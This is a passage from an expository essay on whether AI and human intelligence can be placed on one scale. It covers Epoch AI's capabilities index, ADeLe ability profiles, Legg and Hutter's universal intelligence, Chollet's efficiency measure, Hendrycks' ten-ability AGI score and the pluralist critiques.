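The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Doubling them all and halving the slopes changes no prediction either. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives scores of 125.8 for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 142.3 for o1, from December 2024. Epoch AI's page *GPT-6 Astra* (September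 2026) puts that model at 167. Because the scale has no meaningful zero, this does not mean that GPT-6 Astra is a third more capable than GPT-4.

Differences between scores mean more. Ten extra points multiply a model's odds of success by about 8 on ARC-AGI and by about 2 on WeirdML, wherever on the scale the model starts. In this sense, according to Epoch AI, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that these intervals come from modelling assumptions, as they do with IQ. The objection is sound, because a different curve could stretch some parts of the scale and compress others even if it left the models in the same order.

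Because all the slopes are positive, the formula predicts that a model with higher ability will have a higher expected score on every benchmark. If the formula were exactly right, models could be ranked without choosing how much weight to give each benchmark. Ho and colleagues say that one number can't fully capture a model's abilities, and that they chose it for simplicity.

The formula still works fairly well. On average, it accounted for 71% of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. The ability estimates also agreed with a measure from outside the data, the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes a person. They accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of that length, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data. However, some of this agreement arises because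 newer models do better on both measures.

A simpler check is to compare how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. If scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.73 means that two benchmarks will rank two models in opposite orders nearly one time in four. Opposite rankings are probably more common among models of the same age, since Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that benchmarks with sparse data over many years have higher correlations.

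Epoch AI's index replaces the choice of weights with a choice of benchmarks. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. It warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. Deep Blue would have this problem on the index, as it does on the linear model. Epoch AI also acknowledges that developers can train for particular benchmarks, which would make some models look more capable than they are.

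### What the general component leaves out

Ho and colleagues found a pattern in how models' actual scores departed from the predicted ones, whereas the departures would be random if models differed in only one ability. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which requires interpreting images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

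Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) looked for such patterns across the data behind the ECI. Every benchmark had a positive weight on the first principal component, but that component accounted for only about half the variance, far less than Krakauer's 90%. One likely reason is that Krakauer's core benchmarks all require short answers or small programs, while Epoch AI's analysis covered more varied tasks, including operating a computer, playing video games and understanding video.

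The second component put positive weight on tasks in which a model acts over many steps, such as simulated office work or using a desktop computer, and negative weight on vision and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's and the five that scored lowest were all OpenAI's, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness". The component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI estimated many missing scores from similar models, but the pattern matches what Anthropic was known to be working on at the time.

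Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for why one component is so large, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". If the deep explanation is right, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. If the contingent explanation is right, each ability takes separate work, but developers do all the work at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case. The disagreement resembles the one between Spearman and Thomson over human test scores, except that the contingent explanation here is about what companies decide to do.

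The history of AI offers some support for each. Early language models learned only to predict the next word of fairly unselected text, and they overtook specialised systems on many language tasks, as one would expect in a deep world. But developers now spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which would make less sense if one general improvement raised performance on every task. Claudiness is also mild evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. One possible test is to give models a task unlike anything in their training and see whether the general component predicts the results, but this is hard to do because outsiders don't know what the training data contain.

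The answer affects what benchmark scores can predict. In a deep world, a model that scores higher on known benchmarks should also do better on tasks that nobody has thought to test. In a contingent world, this holds only for tasks that developers have chosen to work on, and the general component lasts only as long as they keep paying to improve all capabilities together.

### Profiles instead of a single number

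A common factor and its meaning depend on which models and benchmarks are in the sample. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by starting from the tasks. Its method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), published in *Nature* in 2026, rates each question on 18 scales before any model attempts it. Eleven scales cover broad abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how much there is to get through, both of which can make a question harder without requiring more of any ability.

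Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. In one well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look. This puzzle might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model rates the questions using written rules, which lets the method cover 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Zhou and colleagues checked that its ratings agree with people's.

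To get a model's profile, the researchers plot how its success rate changes as the demand on each scale rises, and use this to estimate one ability level per scale. The profile does not depend on other models' scores, and it can be compared directly with a question's demands. Suppose a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is too low. The averages would suggest the opposite (2.25 for the model and 1.25 for the question), because the model's strong third ability raises its average even though the question barely uses that ability.

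Zhou and colleagues used the ratings to predict whether each of 15 language models would answer individual questions correctly. Their predictions were better than those from a numerical summary of the question's text or from a language model fine-tuned to predict success from that text. The advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks that were not used to fit the predictors, where a single average is least useful. DeepSeek R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, but a prediction based only on that score would give the model the same chance of solving the easiest problem as the hardest.

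The profiles also bear on whether the general component is deep or contingent. Knowledge levels depended mostly on model size. Models that reason step by step did better at logical and quantitative reasoning, abstraction and, less predictably, social understanding. Developers therefore have at least two ways to improve a model, each of which raises a different part of its profile. Zhou and colleagues also found that many benchmarks require abilities other than the one they are supposed to measure. Two benchmarks that both require some reasoning and some knowledge will correlate even if reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, much as Thomson's overlapping tests do.

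ADeLe is also partly arbitrary. Its designers chose the 18 scales, mostly from existing lists of human and animal abilities, and someone else might have chosen 10 or 30. The demands also correlate moderately with one another across questions, which makes it harder to tell the abilities apart. But a poor choice of scales should lead to poor predictions, so the choice can be tested in a way that a choice of weights cannot.

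### Adding people to the sample

Because models' benchmark scores share a common factor, a new model's scores on several benchmarks can be used to make a reasonable estimate of its score on a similar one. When two models are far apart on the index, the higher one will probably do better on most such tests. Neither prediction requires a belief in a hidden quantity called intelligence. Dhar and colleagues point out that one can define a model's generality as its expected performance over a stated range of tasks, and measure it without assuming that any single trait produces it.

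These conclusions don't extend to people, who are not in the sample. Like g, the factor reflects only differences within the group tested. If every model shared GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage, the factor would not reflect that weakness.

In *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab (2026) added people to the data, in groups ranging from average adults to committees of experts, and fitted the index again. It found that one axis could not describe both people and models. Most people score nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. With the slope and difficulty given above, a person who gets 98% on ARC-AGI should have an ECI of about 164, close to GPT-6 Astra. The same person's science score would put them far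 below any leading model, so no value of C fits both scores. The Policy Lab could place people and models on one axis only by leaving out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

When all the benchmarks were included, a statistical model with four abilities predicted left-out scores much better than one with a single ability. The four abilities correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. The leading AI models scored above every human group on scientific knowledge but below most of them on abstract puzzles, so neither side was ahead on every ability.

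It is much less certain that four axes are the right number than that one is too few. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs settled on the same four axes only after the researchers built in two assumptions: that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that new models tend to improve on their predecessors. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six. The best models were still below the average person on abstract puzzles in those four runs, but had probably moved ahead in the other six.

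## Definitions that give every system one score

A definition written in advance specifies which tasks count, how much each one counts and how to combine the results. Unlike a general factor, it doesn't depend on which people or models are in a sample, so in principle anyone can apply the same rule to a person, an ant or a language model. Existing definitions differ greatly in how they weight tasks.

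### Universal intelligence

The broadest definition covers every task a computer program can simulate. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) drew on expert definitions of human intelligence to define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them with observations and rewards.

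In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins in each round and the agent guesses the number of heads. Suppose a correct guess earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second and so on, for a maximum total of 1. An agent that always guesses one head is right half the time, so its expected total is 0.5. Always guessing two heads gives an expected total of 0.25.

An agent's universal intelligence is the weighted sum of its expected rewards in all environments:

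Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent |
| μ | One environment |
| E | The set of all environments that a program can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect in that environment |
| K(μ) | The length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of the environment |
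| Υ(π) | The agent's score |

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter halve an environment's weight for each extra bit in the shortest program that computes it. An environment with a 20-bit program therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 30-bit program.

Legg and Hutter use Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best one, to justify giving simpler environments more weight. An IQ test might ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits these numbers and gives 58 next. Test-makers treat the simpler pattern as correct, and Legg and Hutter want a measure that, on average, rewards agents for preferring simpler patterns.

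*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights. The justification is incomplete because Occam's razor helps people choose between explanations of the same data. Someone can accept it for that purpose and still care more about success in complicated environments than in simple ones.

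Legg and Hutter's formula orders simple programs sensibly. A program that acts at random scores low. One that records which action has earned the most after each observation scores higher, and one that also remembers the previous step scores higher still. Deep Blue scores below both programs that keep records, because it fails in almost every environment except chess, which has a small weight. The linear model also ranks Deep Blue low, but Legg and Hutter's formula makes the judgement about breadth and depth explicit.

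No computer can calculate the score exactly, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as computable only asymptotically, so a calculation can approach the true value, but no one can confirm that it has reached it. A practical test has to use a sample of environments and a substitute for K.

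### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language. A task that takes one line in one programming language may take a page in another. Legg and Hutter measure length on a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and changing this machine changes the weights. Suppose two agents earn these rewards in two environments:

| | Shortest program, machine 1 | Shortest program, machine 2 | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
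|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 10 bits | 13 bits | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Environment 2 | 13 bits | 10 bits | 0.3 | 0.8 |

On machine 1, the first environment counts eight times as much as the second, so A scores (8 × 0.9) + 0.3 = 7.5 and B scores (8 × 0.4) + 0.8 = 4.0. On machine 2 the weights are swapped, and B leads by 6.8 to 3.3.

The weights can change only by a limited factor. If a 100-bit program lets machine 2 imitate machine 1, describing any environment takes at most 100 more bits on machine 2 than on machine 1. Yet 100 extra bits would divide an environment's weight by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine could change the order of agents, though they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines.

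In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) worked out how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score, which runs from 0 to 1. They describe an environment in which one first action earns full reward forever and any other earns nothing. A reference machine can give this environment 99.9% of the total weight. An agent that takes the right first action then scores above 0.999, and one that takes a wrong one scores below 0.001, however well either performs elsewhere. Since the right action can be any action, the machine's designer can favour whichever agent they prefer.

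The same applies to AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward under the weights of a given machine. AIXI has the highest possible score on its own machine, but on another it can score almost 0 while some other agent scores almost 1. Leike and Hutter also prove that any agent a computer can run, including one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine. Their proof uses an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a particular strategy and gives no reward after it deviates.

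This criticism comes partly from Hutter, who helped to devise the measure. The result concerns the worst case. Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and a ranking that held on every simple, familiar machine would still be of interest. But "natural" is hard to define. One could require that a short program translate between the chosen machine and a standard one, but someone would then have to choose the standard. Markus Müller tried to define the simplest machine mathematically and failed, because the quantity he needed does not exist.

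Leike and Hutter's other main result is that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. If two agents ever act differently after the same history, a short program can recreate that history and then reward only the first agent forever, and another program can do the same for the second. AI therefore can't surpass humans at everything a computer can simulate, because some environments reward only what a human would do. Anyone who predicts that AI will surpass humans at everything must mean a narrower set of tasks, such as the "domains of interest" in Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

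### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some critics argue that universal intelligence is impossible because of a result that David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997. They showed that any two search methods do equally well on average over all possible problems, if every problem has the same weight. A method can therefore do better than average on some problems only by doing worse on others, which is why the result is called "no free lunch".

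Suppose, for example, that a program is given the first two digits of a three-digit binary sequence and must predict the third. Each opening pair is followed by 0 in one of the eight possible sequences and by 1 in another. If all eight are equally likely, every prediction rule is right half the time, whether it is "repeat the last digit" or "switch to the other digit".

The result changes if some sequences are more likely than others. Suppose 000 and 111 each occur a quarter of the time, and the other six share the remaining half equally. Repeating the last digit then works for 000, 111, 011 and 100, which have a total probability of 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12, or two thirds, while switching works one third of the time.

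Legg and Hutter reply to the critics that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't weight all environments equally. A broader reply is that real problems aren't uniformly distributed either. Most possible sequences of digits or arrangements of pixels have no pattern, while speech, weather and faces are full of regularities that a learner can use. A method that exploits common regularities can outperform another on nearly all the problems anyone will face.

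This reply answers the objection to general ability based on the theorem, but we still have to choose the weights. They could depend on program length, how often people face each task, or how much people would pay to have it done. Dhar and colleagues leave the choice open in their definition of generality. Legg and Hutter's formula is close to a special case of that definition in which program length determines the weights. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) points out that weighting environments at all assumes that success in one can be compared with success in another.

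### Giving people and a program the same test

Legg and Hutter were unsure how well people would do on their measure. They expected people to manage in very simple environments, but noted that much of the brain is specialised for processing information from human senses. They suggested that some learning algorithms might score nearly as well as people.

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Comparing humans and AI agents* by comparing people with Q-learning, a simple program that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action leads to in each situation. Both took the same test, although people had an interface designed for them. Test-takers had to find and follow rewards that moved between locations, according to *Mammals, machines and mind games. Who's the smartest?*, an article in The Conversation about the wider project. The rewards guided them, so the test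 needed no language. The test drew its environments from a simplified version of a universal distribution like Legg and Hutter's.

People did no better than Q-learning. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) does not conclude that the two are equally intelligent, and denies that Q-learning is very intelligent. It attributes the result partly to the simplifications, which made the test less general than the theory behind it. It also suggests that the universal distribution put people at a disadvantage. The second explanation is a problem for the whole approach, because the distribution was supposed to make the test fair to every kind of agent.

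The Conversation presented the result as evidence that such tests are falsifiable and as a guide to building better ones. One planned improvement was to add other agents to the environments, which would give more weight to social abilities, where people are strong.

The researchers were already confident that people are more intelligent than Q-learning, and they used this belief to judge the test. Checking a new measure against a clear case is reasonable, just as thermometer makers check their instruments in ice water. But there is no agreed answer to check against when comparing people with a leading AI model of 2026. If a revised test put the model ahead, sceptics could blame the test's weights again.

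Hernández-Orallo's C-test, an earlier test based on related ideas, gave results that fit people better. People continue sequences of letters, and a computable substitute for K determines how complex each sequence is. The sequence "a, d, g, j" has a complexity of 9, and "c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d" has a complexity of 14. Legg and Hutter describe people's results as intuitively reasonable, which is not very surprising because the questions closely resemble those in ordinary IQ tests. Their main criticism is that the test-taker only observes patterns and never has to act on an environment.

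### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

Legg and Hutter score only what an agent does. They accept that a gigantic table of precomputed answers would count as highly intelligent if it earned enough reward. The AI researcher François Chollet would give such a table little or no credit. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise from them.

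Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after 20 hours of practice and the other after 20,000. They are equally skilled, but the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. A third system might play just as well with almost no practice, but only because its programmers had written out a winning strategy, giving it nearly all the knowledge it needed from the start.

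Roughly, the score rises with the difficulty of generalising and falls with the sum of prior knowledge and experience. Generalising is difficult when the situations a system must handle differ a lot from those it has prepared for. For example, playing a familiar game under new rules is harder than playing it again on the same board. Chollet argues that without these corrections, a developer could use unlimited data or built-in knowledge to produce a system with high skill at any number of tasks that might still have almost no ability to handle anything new.

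Chollet's measure scores how efficiently a system learns, while a comparison of ability profiles shows how well it performs. A system could outperform people at every task and still score below them on Chollet's measure if it needed vastly more experience to learn those tasks. Likewise, a quick learner that had only just started would score well while being worse than people at almost everything. Skill is mostly what matters for judging whether AI can do a surgeon's job, but efficiency matters more for predicting how AI will cope with a new disease.

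The measure works best for systems that start with similar knowledge, where differences in skill after the same training must come from how they learn. People and language models are much harder to compare. A model trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, which makes people look more efficient. But human brains have built-in knowledge from hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and it isn't obvious how much of that to count or how to express it in the same units as text.

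Chollet deals with part of this by restricting the comparison. He argues that tests of general AI should use human intelligence as the benchmark and assume knowledge similar to what people have, and his ARC puzzles follow this approach. The range of tasks is deliberately human-centred, and Chollet acknowledges that any measure of intelligence is tied to some range of tasks. The resulting score is meaningful for human-like tasks but leaves out abilities that only other kinds of mind would have.

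The measure also captures only part of what people mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, calls efficient learning a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion amounts to nothing more. A mathematician who proves a difficult theorem seems to show intelligence even if nobody knows how long she took to learn the methods.

### Ten equally weighted abilities

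Hendrycks and colleagues use a definition that is easier to apply, with a well-educated adult as the standard for AGI. They reason that people are the only existing example of general intelligence, so they take ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory in human psychology and give each a maximum of 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
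| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The table shows clearly where one generation of models improved on the last. Of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained, 13 came from mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning, and 10 from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored nothing. The score for storing new long-term memories didn't improve. The table compares models with people less directly. GPT-5's total of 57% doesn't mean that it has 57% of an adult's intelligence, because a point for speed and a point for general knowledge have no common unit except the one the scoring rules create.

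Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to emphasise breadth. As Aguilera Briones points out, an independent theory supplies the list of abilities, which makes it harder to adjust the definition to suit a particular verdict. But the theory doesn't determine the weights, the rule for combining scores or the way to adapt human tests for machines. The definition also leaves unclear whether it is enough for a system to do well when prompted.

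The total also depends on which abilities are included and how they are divided. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the ten abilities with a standard list of 16 from human psychology. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory abilities because they are interested in digital systems. If all 16 had equal weight and GPT-5 scored zero on the missing six, its total would fall from 57% to 36%. The standard list also treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two. Merging the two and averaging their scores would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to 61%.

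Leaving out smell and touch is sensible for some purposes, such as hiring office workers, but an employer hiring kitchen staff would want both included. Whether the weights are equal also depends on how abilities are divided up, because splitting one ability into two doubles its influence.

### Generalised means

To make weaknesses count for more, Fourati replaces the ordinary average with a generalised mean, which has an adjustable exponent p. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, it is

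M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p)/n]^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the ordinary arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and with p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score in the profile. The profiles X = (90, 80, 20) and Y = (60, 60, 60) show the effect:

| Rule | p | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 63.3 | 60 |
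| Geometric mean | 0 | 52.4 | 60 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 40.8 | 60 |
| Lowest score | −∞ | 20 | 60 |

Y's scores are all the same, so its mean is the same for every p. X has the higher mean only when p is above about 0.66.

Lowering p changes how much each task counts, although the formula still appears to weight them equally. With the geometric mean, an extra point on task 3 raises X's total 4.5 times as much as an extra point on task 1, because X's score on task 1 is 4.5 times as high. With the harmonic mean, the ratio is about 20. For Y, all three tasks count the same under every rule. Each system's weaknesses therefore determine which tasks matter most to its score.

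Fourati argues for a low p on the grounds that abilities depend on one another. In people, poor working memory limits reasoning, and very uneven abilities tend to go with impairment. Complex machines likewise often perform only as well as their weakest part. This is a good argument when one weakness holds back everything else. But GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories and still got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing on the same test. Its poor memory would matter much more to someone who wanted the model to learn a job over several months. How heavily to penalise a weakness therefore depends on the work a system has to do.

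Fourati averages the results over all values of the exponent p from −1 to 1 instead of choosing one. This gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. By the same rule, X scores about 52, behind Y. This ranking depends on the range chosen, and a range limited to values close to 1 would put X ahead.

The result also depends heavily on the small number that Fourati substitutes for a score of zero. Replacing GPT-5's zero in the table above with 1% gives a geometric mean of 39%, and replacing it with 0.0001% gives 15%, even though no test of GPT-5's memory could distinguish a score of 1% from one of 0.0001%.

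If abilities limit one another, the stricter rules show where an improvement would help most. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for long-term memory storage and is otherwise identical. The arithmetic mean rises only from 57% to 60%, but the geometric mean reaches 54%.

Versions of GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of difficult abstract puzzles. Fourati cites these results as outside support for the new measure, because its 24% is closer to them than the ordinary average of 58% is. This is weak evidence, since the percentage on any test depends on how hard its questions are, and scores on an easier set of puzzles would have been closer to the ordinary average.

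Even if researchers agreed on the weights and the combining rule, a single score would still hide some differences. If one system solves the five easiest of ten tasks and another solves every second task in order of difficulty, both average 50%, but only the first is predictable. Dhar and colleagues propose looking at how success changes as tasks get harder, and they count a system as more general if its successes are less scattered. This is a useful addition to the average for AI models with similar strengths. Comparing a person with a computer this way requires an order of difficulty that suits both, but multiplying two 20-digit numbers would be among the hardest tasks for the person and among the easiest for the computer.

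## The case against a single scale, and the replies

Reference machines, lists of abilities and rules for combining scores all have to be chosen by someone. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no such choice can give intelligence a single correct scale. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments.
2. There are a great many possible goals and environments.
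3. Nobody can sort these into types and weight the types without making arbitrary choices.
4. Across different kinds of mind, success at one type of goal correlates only weakly with success at another.
5. Therefore no non-arbitrary scale runs from less to more intelligent.

The definition resembles Legg and Hutter's and is easy to satisfy, since anything that uses information to pursue a goal has some intelligence. Nothing finite could achieve every goal in every environment, so intelligence comes in degrees. The definition is based only on what a system can do, so people who think intelligence depends on how a system reaches its answers would reject it.

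Having many goals and environments doesn't by itself rule out a good summary. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules moving at different speeds, yet one number, the temperature, summarises their motion for many purposes. Temperature works because the average energy of the molecules determines which way heat flows when the air touches something else. An average over tasks has no comparable role in nature, so someone has to decide which tasks to include and how much each counts.

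Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a designer carefully building a single scale. The designer sorts tasks into types, weights them, scores a system on each and combines the scores, perhaps with a formula that penalises serious incompetence. Model X might then give the system an intelligence score of 3.56, but there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different score. Leike and Hutter's results on reference machines support the same conclusion.

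Using human abilities as the standard doesn't help much. It favours tasks that people find easy, such as learning a language, over tasks they find hard, such as reasoning about abstract propositions. It also favours places where people can function. A person on the sea floor and a language model on a server in the desert with no power can both achieve very few goals, but neither failure is much evidence about intelligence. The human standard also changes over time, as when people considered mastery of chess a high point of human intellect until machines achieved it.

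The claim about Model Y is too strong. No set of positive weights puts GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5 on the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues scored. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves write that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Their argument rules out a unique scale that ranks every pair, but many pairs still have a clear order.

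Arbitrary weights would also matter less if abilities were correlated. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that intellectual skills correlate poorly between species and, to some extent, within them. They draw partly on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that people have several separate intelligences. Their claim is hard to reconcile with the positive manifold in people, but it has much better support across kinds of mind. When the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab put people and AI models into one sample, no single axis could describe both. Ranking people against machines on a single scale therefore loses far more information than ranking people against each other.

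Desmond and Haslam, in *What is intelligent life?*, suggest why abilities that go together in people may not go together in other animals or AI. As children grow up, skilful tool use develops alongside impulse control, number skills and an understanding of other minds, so one of these is good evidence of the others. Someone who speaks a complex language can almost certainly plan dinner too. On their account, we can infer this because language is a sign that the speaker is human, and humans plan well. The same kind of inference fails for a sea otter that uses tools, and there is no obvious reason to trust it for a chatbot that speaks fluently.

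### Weights chosen for a purpose

One reply is that the weights do depend on human interests, but that this is not a serious problem. Comparisons of economic output have the same difficulty. Suppose country A produces 100 tonnes of wheat and 20 tractors a year, and country B produces 60 tonnes and 30 tractors. If a tractor costs as much as 3 tonnes of wheat, A's output is worth 160 tonnes and B's is worth 150. If a tractor costs as much as 5 tonnes, A's output is worth 200 tonnes and B's is worth 210. The ranking depends on prices, but economists find it useful to compare national output because prices reflect what people will give up for each product.

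Most price changes also don't reverse a large difference in output. A country that produces 1,000 tonnes and 25 tractors has greater output than B unless a tractor is worth more than 188 tonnes. Similarly, an employer could weight tasks by the hours staff spend on them, and an AI system that came out far ahead would probably stay ahead if those hours changed a little.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's wording already allows for this reply. They describe general intelligence as relative to "the range of goals and environments of interest", and someone with a definite purpose can specify that range. They also propose abandoning the categories of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence, but their argument doesn't require that. A description such as "above the median adult on these ten tests" is useful even if other people would have chosen different tests.

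A rough scale may also be good enough for questions that need only a rough answer. *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, a post on a discussion site, objects to charts that place animals, humans and AI on one line. One commenter on the post expects AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years. If that happens, a chart covering many decades could show AI passing humans at a single point without being very misleading. But the chart would be useless for deciding which work to give an AI system during those five years.

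*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, from the newsletter AGI Friday, calls the objection that intelligence has many dimensions a quibble. It concedes that chimpanzees may be smarter than people in a few specific ways, but points out that people can irrigate deserts and eradicate diseases, and that chimpanzees survive because people let them. This in effect weights abilities by how much power they give. These weights make sense if the question is whether AI could become dangerous, although power also depends on population, tools and institutions, so a person alone in a forest has very little of it.

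### The parody about size

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), a parody by Garfinkel and colleagues, offers seven arguments that machines can never be larger than humans. One of them, which AGI Friday quotes at length, is that "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning, because it might refer to height, volume or weight, and people differ in all three. The mock conclusion is that, since largeness can be measured in infinitely many ways, any future machine will surely be larger than humans by some measures and smaller by others.

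The conclusion is absurd, because a cargo ship is larger than a person by every measure anyone would use. The parody shows that one thing can exceed another on every measure, even when there are many. Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't claim otherwise. They expect people to keep some advantages over AI, but they base this forecast on differences in architecture.

The parody also doesn't show that intelligence is as easy to rank as size. If two statues have the same shape and material, the taller one also has more volume and weight, so all three measures rank them the same way. The measures can disagree when shapes differ. For example, a ladder may be taller than a person but lighter. Comparing people with AI systems is more like comparing the person with the ladder, because their patterns of ability are so different.

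### Kelly's stronger claim

The technology writer Kevin Kelly goes further than Chilson and Schwitzgebel. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on the website The Technium, he argues that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. If intelligence had only one dimension, he argues, we should be able to rank animals as different as a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, but there is no scientific evidence for such an order. He compares the idea of a single scale to the old belief that evolution is a ladder with humans at the top.

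*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, answers with an example from baseball. A centre fielder has to run, throw and hit, which are separate skills. Every major-league centre fielder still plays the position better than the post's author, because they are all far better at each skill. Being better at every skill, or dominance, gives "smarter than humans" a clear meaning without a common scale.

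A commenter on the post objects that we know the component skills of a centre fielder much better than those of intelligence. The objection is fair, because dominance always depends on a list of tasks. But once people agree on a list, they can check whether an AI system is ahead on every task. Kelly's word "meaningless" is therefore wrong, although the example does not affect Chilson and Schwitzgebel's conclusion about scales.

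Kelly also predicts that no single AI will do everything better than people, arguing that engineers always face trade-offs and a general-purpose system can't beat specialised ones. The trade-off is real, but it doesn't show that people would beat the general system at anything. A general AI system might lose to a chess program at chess and to a translation program at translation, and still beat a person at both.

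### Realists and pluralists

Some of this disagreement is about what intelligence is, as well as how to measure it. Oldenburg and colleagues distinguish realists from pluralists. Realists think that intelligence is one universal process, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists think that intelligence consists of many different processes, each of which makes sense only in its own context, so comparisons between very different systems are impossible or meaningless. They present these views as the ends of a spectrum, and a researcher may be a realist on one point and a pluralist on another.

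Realism doesn't guarantee a single ranking. One map of a region may show the roads accurately and another the rivers, and neither is simply closer to the truth. Two minds could likewise approximate a universal process in different respects. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the existence of an optimal process doesn't mean all systems fall on one line. A ranking can also be useful without realism. Economies can be usefully ranked by output, for example, even though wheat and tractors have no common substance.

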